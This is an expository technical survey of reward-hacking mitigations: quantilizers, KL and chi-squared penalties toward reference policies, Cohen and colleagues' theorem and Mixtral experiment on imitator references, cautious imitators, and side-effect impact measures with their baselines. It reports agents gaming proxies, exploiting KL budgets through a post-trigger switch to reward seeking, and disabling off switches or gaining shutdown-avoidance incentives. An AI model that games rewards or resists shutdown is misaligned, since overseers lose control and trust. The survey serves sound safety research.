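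Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out what the guarantee assumes. The reference must be adequate, meaning that its expected hidden cost is below some known level. There must also be a limit to how far an action's true value can exceed its proxy value. Without that limit, large hidden benefits could offset large hidden harms in the reference, and the quantilizer might keep the harms while discarding the benefits. For example, if leaving prices alone had a large hidden benefit, the 10% quantilizer would lose it entirely. Carey proves that without the limit, only imitating the reference has any guarantee. A strategy that sometimes takes an action the reference never takes can also do arbitrarily badly.

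Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies, using human play as the reference. In one task, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the agent that maximized this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizing agent on all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, with f at 1%, and somewhat worse on the other two. The assumptions held on only one of the three tasks, a pinball game where quantilizers did worse than imitation. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand human games, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem covers.

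The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions, as MIRI notes. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps in a row, each with a 1% chance under the reference, for a total chance of 1 in 10^20. A 1% quantilizer that chooses each step separately can take all ten with certainty. Quantilizing over whole ten-step plans would cap the chance at 1 in 10^18, but it requires ranking all the plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, on the assumption that costs at different steps are independent, which does not hold for the ten-step disaster.

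### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL limit can also fail to constrain the proxy reward. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and ask whether the error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target for the average proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy meets both. Under this policy, rewards above a huge threshold t occur with probability c/t. Each of these rewards is at least t, so together they contribute at least c to the average.

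Suppose the reference's chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and we want to add at least 100 to the average reward. With t at a million, we have to raise the probability of such an error from 1 in 10^18 to 1 in 10,000, which adds about 0.003 nats of KL divergence. With t at a billion, the same gain adds about 0.000005 nats. If the chance of an error above t were instead e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the same gain with t at a million would add about 100 nats.

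The new policy behaves exactly like the reference except in a vanishing fraction of cases. If true utility is not heavy-tailed, those cases cannot contribute much to it, so expected utility is no higher than the reference's. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without bound as β approaches zero. They acknowledge that errors in practice are probably not independent of utility.

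Whether errors are heavy-tailed depends on the reference policy as well as the reward model. For example, a reward model's error might double each time a reply repeats a certain phrase. If the reference makes each further repetition an eighth as likely as the last, the chance of an error above t falls roughly as 1/t³, so the error is heavy-tailed. With the same reward model but a reference that never repeats the phrase more than ten times, the error can double at most ten times, so it has no heavy tail.

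Their tests show some of this dependence. They could not observe errors directly, so they looked at the distribution of rewards, reasoning that light-tailed rewards strongly suggest light-tailed errors. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored text from two sources:

- For 30,000 sequences of uniformly random tokens, the result was ambiguous. The rewards had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and one of the diagnostic plots had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.
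- For 16,000 sequences from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, the rewards were approximately normal and therefore light-tailed.

A smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B also gave light-tailed rewards on random tokens. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama result because nobody would use random text as a reference policy.

Sampling reveals little about extremely rare replies, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Keeping only the best 1 in about 600,000 of Llama's replies would gain far more for the same divergence. For this pair of models, then, the dangerous policies would be an inefficient way to raise reward, though a different search might find a better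 sequence.

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely with an ordinary KL penalty, but they expect little gain in true utility if a team caps the divergence instead and the error is heavy-tailed. Capping the reward removes the problem, so the theorem does not apply to a pass/fail verifier, although the bound on single events still does.

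### Defining reward hacking relative to a reference

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. Under this definition, a reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does.

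Both parts of the definition depend on the reference. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few automated cars drive among human drivers, and the true aim is short commutes. Average speed is a good proxy under normal human driving, but cars optimized for it block the on-ramps so that highway traffic flows freely. If many drivers in the reference already blocked on-ramps, average speed might not correlate with short commutes, in which case it would not count as a proxy. The reference also sets the threshold for true reward, so a policy with a true reward of 10 is hacking relative to a reference that earns 12, but not relative to one that earns 8.

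Laidlaw and colleagues use the definition to prove a lower bound on true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1−r²) · χ²))

Each gain is the improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence of P from Q is the average of P/Q under P, minus 1. Here it compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and divergence are both 1, true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. If the divergence is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference. The bound applies only to policies that never visit a combination with zero probability under the reference.

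The χ² penalty differs from the usual KL penalty partly in using the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm, so it penalizes large increases in probability far more. The table compares three limits, each just loose enough to allow a 50% quantilizer, which samples from the better half of the reference distribution.

| Limit | Most it allows for a 1-in-a-million event | Most it allows for a 1-in-a-trillion event |
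|---|---|---|
| KL at most 0.69 nats | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| χ² at most 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| No action more than twice as likely | 2 in a million | 2 in a trillion |

Under the χ² limit, unlike the KL limit, a safer reference gives a much safer model. The χ² limit also helps when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. The proof by Laidlaw and colleagues implies that proxy reward can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations, so if its variance under the reference is finite, it cannot grow without limit as the χ² divergence approaches zero.

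The other change is to compare the states that the policies reach as well as the actions they choose, because small differences in action can add up. At 0.01 nats per action, a task of 1,000 actions has a total divergence of 10 nats, enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million course of events to 76%. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on differences in action, averaged over time, can guarantee an improvement in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but not for an agent that takes many steps. Kwa and colleagues add that their theorem still applies to KL divergence between states, so comparing states does not by itself solve the problem of heavy tails.

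The experiments covered traffic, diabetes treatment, pandemic policy with a proxy that ignored political costs, a chatbot whose proxy was a small reward model, and a grid where a robot could stand in a sprinkler and see every tomato plant as watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
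|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up well below its reference. In the diabetes simulation, nearly all of the improvement came from comparing states, and switching from KL to χ² added little. In the tomato grid it was the other way around. The chatbot's gain from χ² was smaller than the variation between runs with KL. Each figure also uses the penalty strength that gave that method the highest true reward, which a team with only a proxy could not identify. The theory suggests a strength, but it depends on r, so the team would have to measure the true reward on at least a sample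 of the reference's behavior.

A better divergence does not make up for a poor reference. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound guarantees a near-optimal policy if the reference is near-optimal. They also construct cases where a better policy exists within the reference's support but the bound does not guarantee any improvement. The bound is no use if every improvement requires a state that the reference never visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bases another training method on the same definition, so its account of hacking also depends on the reference.

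### When no good reference policy exists

For many tasks, nobody has a policy worth staying close to. For these tasks, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes using a mediocre reference only for comparison. The method trains a policy on the proxy reward, has people choose between examples of its behavior and the reference's, and learns a correction to the reward from their choices. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the correction favors lowering the reward of the worse behavior over raising that of the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from proxies that assign too much reward. The method then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats these steps.

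Training never penalizes the policy for leaving the reference, so the reference's performance does not limit the policy's. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed substantially fewer human judgments. The reference still has to provide a useful contrast, because people's comparisons cannot reveal a flaw in the proxy if both examples exploit it equally. In such cases, the algorithm can drop the reference and instead compare the two policies that differ most among those that could still be optimal.

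## When the reference policy is itself a learned model

Developers rarely have an explicit probability distribution for the policy they trust. They may trust careful people, but nobody can look up how likely those people are to give each possible reply. So developers train a model to imitate them and use it as the reference policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty toward such an imitator can fail even if the people it imitates are entirely safe, and that more training data hardly helps.

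### The gap between the imitator and the people

Training the imitator on people's actions makes KL(trusted||imitator) small, where "trusted" is the policy those people follow. The penalty makes KL(agent||imitator) small. The developers want KL(agent||trusted) to be small, but the other two being small doesn't guarantee this, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do, so two towns that are each within 5 miles of a third are within 10 miles of each other.

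Cohen and colleagues prove this with two coins. The trusted policy is a coin that never lands heads. The imitator and the agent both use a second coin, which sometimes does. Suppose the second coin lands heads 1% of the time. Then KL(trusted||imitator) is about 0.01 nats and KL(agent||imitator) is zero, but KL(agent||trusted) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the trusted policy never does. Making heads rarer on the second coin brings KL(trusted||imitator) closer to zero, but KL(agent||trusted) stays infinite.

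The gap can also be finite but large. Suppose people delete a user's files once in a billion decisions, the imitator gives deletion a probability of 1%, and the agent deletes files half the time. The agent's KL divergence is 1.6 nats from the imitator and 9.7 nats from the people. The bound on rare events in the previous section uses the imitator's probability, so a KL limit of 1 nat caps the probability of deletion at 36%. If the people's own policy could serve as the reference, the cap would be 5.9%.

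Without any optimization, this imitator would delete files only 1% of the time. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction. In the earlier paper, they worry about adding RL to the imitator, not about imitation alone.

### Why a Bayesian imitator cannot rule out simple behavior

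The coins show only that a gap is possible. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how an agent can exploit one, for an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This is a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable way of predicting, with a simplicity prior over the programs. The imitator averages the programs' predictions, giving more weight to programs that have predicted well so far. The proof goes as follows:

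1. Choose an event that has never happened in the agent's history. One example in the paper is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House.
2. Take any program that predicts people's actions. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event happens and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The second program is at most Δ bits longer. Δ is the length of the shortest descriptions of the reward function, the event and a number that tells the search for a high-reward policy when to stop, plus a constant d. The second program's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first program's.
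4. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no data can change the ratio of their weights.
5. The same holds for every program in the mixture, so the programs that switch have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. After the event, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
6. Switching to the reward-seeking policy therefore costs at most Δ bits of KL divergence, or 0.69Δ nats. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser bound that also holds.)

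The switch adds to the KL divergence only once, however long the agent goes on seeking reward. The agent can imitate people with almost no divergence until a suitable event occurs, then use its whole KL budget on the switch. The people's good record offers no protection, because the switching programs predict that record just as well. The result is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behavior, such as taking control of the reward signal, and the agent is capable enough to find that behavior. Cohen and colleagues consider both conditions plausible for advanced agents.

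The amount of training data does not appear in Δ. More data only means that more events have already happened, so the ones that have not may take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the fact that reaching a new timestep is always unprecedented. For example, an agent that has run for a million steps will soon reach step 2^20, and one that has run for a trillion will soon reach step 2^40. Apart from the fixed number of bits needed to specify "a power of two", it takes 5 bits to write 20 and 6 bits to write 40. A million times as much experience adds only about one bit to the event's description.

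The theorem does not give a value for Δ. Cohen and colleagues call d small, since it covers only the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But if the code and descriptions together took 200 bytes, Δ would be 1,600 bits and the bound would be about 1,100 nats. In that case, the theorem would not show that a lifetime limit of 10 nats fails. An agent allowed to diverge by 0.05 nats per token, however, could reach 1,100 nats in 22,000 tokens.

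Δ also depends on a second reference distribution, the simplicity prior of the imitator that serves as the KL penalty's reference. On a universal machine where the switch takes 20 fewer bits to describe, the bound on the KL penalty for switching falls by about 14 nats. Data can outweigh the prior in familiar situations, but no data can distinguish programs that differ only after an unprecedented event. Someone choosing a learned reference therefore has to consider both whose behavior it imitates and what its training favors in situations the data do not cover.

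A different divergence might help, but some are worse. Total variation distance limits how much probability the agent can move but not where. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself. The χ² divergence from the previous section looks more promising, because the same proof bounds the χ² divergence of a full switch only by 2^Δ − 1, which is too high for the theorem to show that switching requires only a small divergence.

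### The experiment with Mixtral

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model much weaker than current ones. The base model wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and an RL agent wrote the teacher's. The agent's reward, between 0 and 1, was a separate model's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. The reference policy was the same base model writing the teacher's lines.

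They first tried a fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy with enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy network that held the agent to a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more of these rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher could not ensure silence, but it used almost all of its budget to make silence more likely. In both cases, the first few replies used much of the budget, and continued silence after that used little.

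GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy with less optimization.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total budget, which cut the 20-nat agent's average limit from 0.08 to 0.04 nats per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, whereas the agents should have stayed closer to the base model if divergence per token determined how strange their behavior was. A longer conversation leaves more text after the switch, which is why they recommend counting total divergence.

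Cohen and colleagues infer the gap between the imitator and the people rather than measuring it in the experiment. They doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. Since e^10 is about 22,000, they guess that the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data. This is plausible, but nobody counted such conversations.

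The experiment also did not test the theorem's claim that near-optimal behavior is simple because a short program can search for it. The agent's silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. The experiment included no unprecedented event to trigger the switch, and the outcome was bad rather than catastrophic. The evidence comes from six training runs, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh in which the agent had learned too little. They did find that an agent can push a language model into a simple pattern and keep it there at a small KL penalty.

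*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards from a judge model and varied the weight of the KL penalty from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight. This result fits the argument but doesn't isolate the cause of the hacking, since a KL penalty toward a perfect reference can also allow it.

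### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator works as follows:

1. Rank the candidate programs by posterior weight.
2. Keep every program whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the programs ranked above it.
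3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining programs gives it.
4. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the programs disagree. Use the rest to ask the demonstrator, the person whose behavior the imitator is learning, to choose the action.

Suppose two programs remain, with equal weight.

| | Reply | Wait | Delete files | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 70% | 30% | 0% | n/a |
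| Second program | 60% | 35% | 5% | n/a |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 65% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

If the first program is correct, the people never delete files. An agent penalized for diverging from the Bayesian average can still delete them and incur a finite penalty, but the penalty is infinite if the cautious imitator is the reference instead.

The guarantee holds because, if the true policy is among the remaining programs, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Lowering the reference probability can only raise log(π/π_ref), so KL(agent||cautious imitator) is at least as large as KL(agent||trusted). Any limit on the first therefore applies to the second, and the triangle inequality is no longer needed. The guarantee restores only the protection that the people's own policy would give, which is weak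 against harmful actions that they take only rarely.

The people's true policy remains among the candidates at all times with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. For 99% confidence, α can be at most 1% of w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general method for estimating w, which depends on the programming language, and they see no clear criterion for choosing the language. If the true policy takes 20 more bits to describe in another language, w is about a million times smaller and α has to shrink in proportion. A smaller α keeps more programs among the candidates, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

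They prove that requests become rare over time, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum. But the bound on this sum is proportional to 1/(α³w), so making both α and w a million times smaller raises it by a factor of 10^24. In their simulation, an imitator chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if its choices clearly departed from their tastes. It considered about 530,000 programs, with α at 10^(−14). Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run and no client quit. This is much better than the theory guarantees, since the bound for this case is about 2 × 10^50, which would allow a request at every step of a run this long.

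In the simulation, the true policy was one of the candidates. The theorems assume this too, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that including a real person's policy among the candidates is often infeasible. Even if everything works, someone has to be available to answer requests, and an agent that stays close to human behavior may miss good methods that no person would try.

In another approach, the agent decides when to ask for help based on how unfamiliar a situation is, which avoids computing weights for every program. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even where some mistakes are permanent. They assume that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. The guarantee weakens quickly as more dimensions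 are needed to describe a state. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. They do not show that the agent stays within a KL limit of the mentor.

### Attempts to approximate the cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues could not test their proposal because nobody knew a feasible way to approximate the cautious imitator. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related theoretical proposal, which is to search for cautious but plausible hypotheses in order to bound the probability of harm. It also leaves practical use as an open problem.

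Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) built a system with a similar form in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They trained several LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights) on one frozen language model. The system commits to an answer only if the lowest probability any adapter gives it exceeds the highest probability any adapter gives each alternative. On multiple-choice questions, it committed 73–91% of the time, with 89–98% accuracy. When the researchers corrupted the context, it still committed on 65–71% of questions, down from 87–92%. They tested question answering and did not train an agent to exploit whatever the adapters had in common.

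Shared errors are the main weakness of such an ensemble. If every member gives silence a probability of 1 in 22,000, so does their minimum. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much diversity ensembles lose when their members share part of their training. According to their fitted formula, models that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement found between independently trained models, and models that separate only for the last tenth lose about 82%. Pairs of LoRA adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as fully trained branches from the same late checkpoint. Disagreement between independently trained models appears to capture a growing share of their error as model size increases, which is somewhat encouraging.

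Models from different developers might share fewer errors. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, assuming that at least s are safe but not knowing which. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. The probability of accepting it is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that output, divided by the average of all k. If three models give an output probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 10%, and s is 2, the chance of acceptance is about 3%. The algorithm abstains after R failed attempts. The chance that it returns an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

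With s at 1, the algorithm accepts each output in proportion to its lowest probability under any model, as the cautious imitator does, but it abstains where the imitator would ask for help. A single malicious model can then force it to abstain. Even the output distributions of well-behaved language models may overlap so little that the algorithm rarely produces an answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the protection, and proposes identifying and excluding those models.

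An option that takes less computation is to penalize divergence from several reference models. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to penalizing divergence from a single combined reference, the models' weighted geometric mean rescaled to sum to one. Suppose three equally weighted models give an action probabilities of 1%, 1% and 1 in 100 million. Their ordinary average is 0.67%, their geometric mean before rescaling is 0.01%, and their minimum is 1 in 100 million. The combined reference is therefore more cautious than an average, but one well-informed model cannot rule out an action unless it gives the action a probability of exactly zero. Rescaling also removes the leftover probability that the cautious imitator would use to ask for help.

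## Choosing the baseline for an impact measure

A KL penalty keeps an agent's choices close to those of a reference policy, whereas an impact measure penalizes the effects of the agent's choices by comparing the world with a baseline. An impact measure is meant to discourage side effects that the agent's designers didn't think to list. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase in its path. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would still have to foresee everything else the robot might damage.

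*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* splits such a penalty into two parts that designers can choose separately. At each step, the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward, s_{t+1} is the state after the action, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state and d measures the deviation between them. A suitable β makes the penalty large enough to stop the agent from breaking the vase to save a few seconds, but small enough that it will still break eggs to make an omelette.

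### Candidate baselines

There are five main candidates:

- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction from the start: the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.
- Previous state: the world just before the latest action.
- Expected behavior: the world as it would be if the agent had done what people expected of it.

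Inaction from the start goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, who used a full probability distribution rather than a single state. Their baseline is the distribution over worlds, given that nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To give this event some probability, they imagine that the "on" signal passes through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They describe each world w by a long list V_w of variables, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their measures is the largest change in the probability of any combination of values:

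R = max_w |P(V_w | on) − P(V_w | off)|

Because the measure compares probabilities, effects that the AI cannot predict hardly count. An AI might change the result of a close election by serving one fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits, but if it could not foresee this, the probabilities barely change.

### Relative reachability

The deviation measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* has this formula:

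d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. R(x; y), the reachability of y from x, is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y. If γ is below 1, delays lower reachability. If γ is 1, reachability is just the best chance of ever getting there, so only irreversible changes count. The max(…, 0) ignores states that have become easier to reach.

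Suppose the world consists of three vases, each intact or broken, which gives eight states. The baseline has all three intact, and γ is 1. After breaking one vase, the agent can reach only four of the eight states, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and the third to 0.875. A simpler penalty, unreachability, measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It equals 1 in all three cases, so an agent that has to break one vase has no reason to spare the others.

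The penalty weights every state equally, at 1/|S|, so it depends on how the designers list the states. Suppose a room contains a vase and a window. If the list records each only as intact or broken, there are four states, and breaking either object puts half of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. If the list also records which of nine places an intact vase stands in, there are 20 states. Breaking the vase then puts 18 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.9, while the penalty for breaking the window is still 0.5.

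### Interference, offsetting and delayed effects

When DeepMind researchers introduced relative reachability, they compared three baselines in small grid worlds. For each penalty, they chose the β that performed best by the designers' true criteria, which the agent never saw. A failure in these tests is therefore unlikely to come from a badly chosen β, but the successes may overstate how well the penalties would work without this tuning.

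In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent must reach a goal square, and can do so equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With relative reachability and the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish away, because once the person eats it, some states that were reachable at the start no longer are. This behavior is called interference. With either inaction baseline, the person eats the dish in the baseline too, so the agent left it alone. Changing only the baseline raised the score from 0 to nearly 1, on a scale where 0 is the undesired behavior and 1 is the best possible.

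Unreachability passed this test even with the starting state as the baseline, but only because the agent could never return to that state. The penalty was always at its maximum, so it had no influence on what the agent did.

In the Vase world, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, in an episode of 20 steps. If the baseline is inaction from the start of the episode, a rescued vase counts as a deviation, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. If the penalty for the deviation is 1 per step and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase safe adds a penalty of 15, while putting it back to break stops the penalty from accumulating.

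Stepwise inaction avoided offsetting because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it. The starting-state baseline also avoided it, since the vase is intact in that baseline. Even with inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent did not offset if the measure counted only irreversible losses. It could always put the vase back, so taking it off incurred no penalty and the agent had no reason to offset. Offsetting therefore depends on the deviation measure as well as the baseline.

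Stepwise inaction has a different weakness. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, one step later the vase is falling whether or not the agent acts, so the baseline includes the vase breaking. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which compares two imagined futures. In the first, the agent takes its action and then does nothing. In the second, it does nothing from now on. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the penalty applies when the agent drops it.

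Rollouts penalize an agent for a delayed effect but give it no reason to prevent that effect afterward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that has to open the front door to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the door was never opened and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) adds the case of a car that has accelerated toward a red light and a pedestrian.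 Doing nothing now means driving on, so stepwise inaction gives the car no reason to brake.

The agent should thus undo its own effects in the door example but not in the conveyor belt example. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the difference is whether the effect is part of the task, and neither inaction baseline captures it. They suggest keeping the baseline of inaction from the start and changing the task reward, so that the agent receives it in every state where the vase is safe, not only at the moment of rescue. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the finished state. Some tasks have no finished state and give small rewards along the way. And an agent that keeps receiving reward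 after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down.

Another proposal is to limit how far back the baseline reaches. Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the last state in which the agent earned a reward, which works if rewards are rare. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) considers planning over a fixed window and comparing the plan with inaction over the same window. The agent would still close a door it had just opened, but it would not reverse changes from long ago that people may have since arranged their lives around. However, the agent could still offset its effects within the window, and the comparison would miss effects that occur after the window ends.

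The table shows which faults each baseline has. The experiments did not include the previous-state or expected-behavior baselines, so their entries follow from the definitions.

| Baseline | Interferes with changes that would happen anyway? | Undoes its own useful work? | Misses delayed effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Not in the Vase world | Only those after the episode ends |
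| Inaction from the start | No | Yes, unless only irreversible losses count | Only those after the episode ends |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | Yes without rollouts; with them, no reason to prevent the effect later |
| Previous state | Yes | No | Only those after the episode ends |
| Expected behavior | Not if people expected the change | Not if people expected the work to last | Depends how far ahead people's expectations reach |

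Using the previous state as the baseline has another problem, which Alex Turner raised in the comments on Vika's post. Turner developed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. A running agent can achieve many of these goals, but it can achieve almost none once it lets people switch it off, so with this baseline the penalty for accepting shutdown is large.

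The DeepMind researchers also tested the agent in a world where it could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. None of the penalties led the agent to disable the switch when the baseline was the starting state. When the baseline was inaction from the start, the relative reachability penalty led the agent to disable it, unless the researchers changed the formula to penalize gains in reachability as well as losses. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that a separate implementation for another paper gave similar results overall, except with the starting-state baseline in this world. The finding on off switches is therefore less secure than those on interference and offsetting.

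### Preserving future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues later derived a similar penalty from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same world afterward. Their agent earns an auxiliary reward for being able to complete a future task, which they draw uniformly at random from all possible goal states. If the agent breaks the vase, it can no longer earn anything from a future task of putting flowers in the vase.

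Without a baseline, this reward causes interference. For example, an agent that might later have a task involving a person's lunch has a reason to take the lunch away. Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive as present if, when the task reward is removed and only the auxiliary reward remains, some policy earns more than the baseline policy (for example, doing nothing).

Their smallest example has two states. By default the world moves from x₀ to x₁ and can never return, but the agent can hold it at x₀. If F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the future task requires x₀ or x₁, the agent has an interference incentive whenever

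F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With γ at 0.99, the designers could remove the incentive only by making x₁ at least 100 times as likely as x₀ to be the goal. Choosing different future tasks is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

A baseline does fix it. The method runs the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the agent has taken, which leads to a state s′. It then imagines a second agent that starts the future task from s′, and pays out only when both have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, the value of task i becomes

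V_i(s, s′) = γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))

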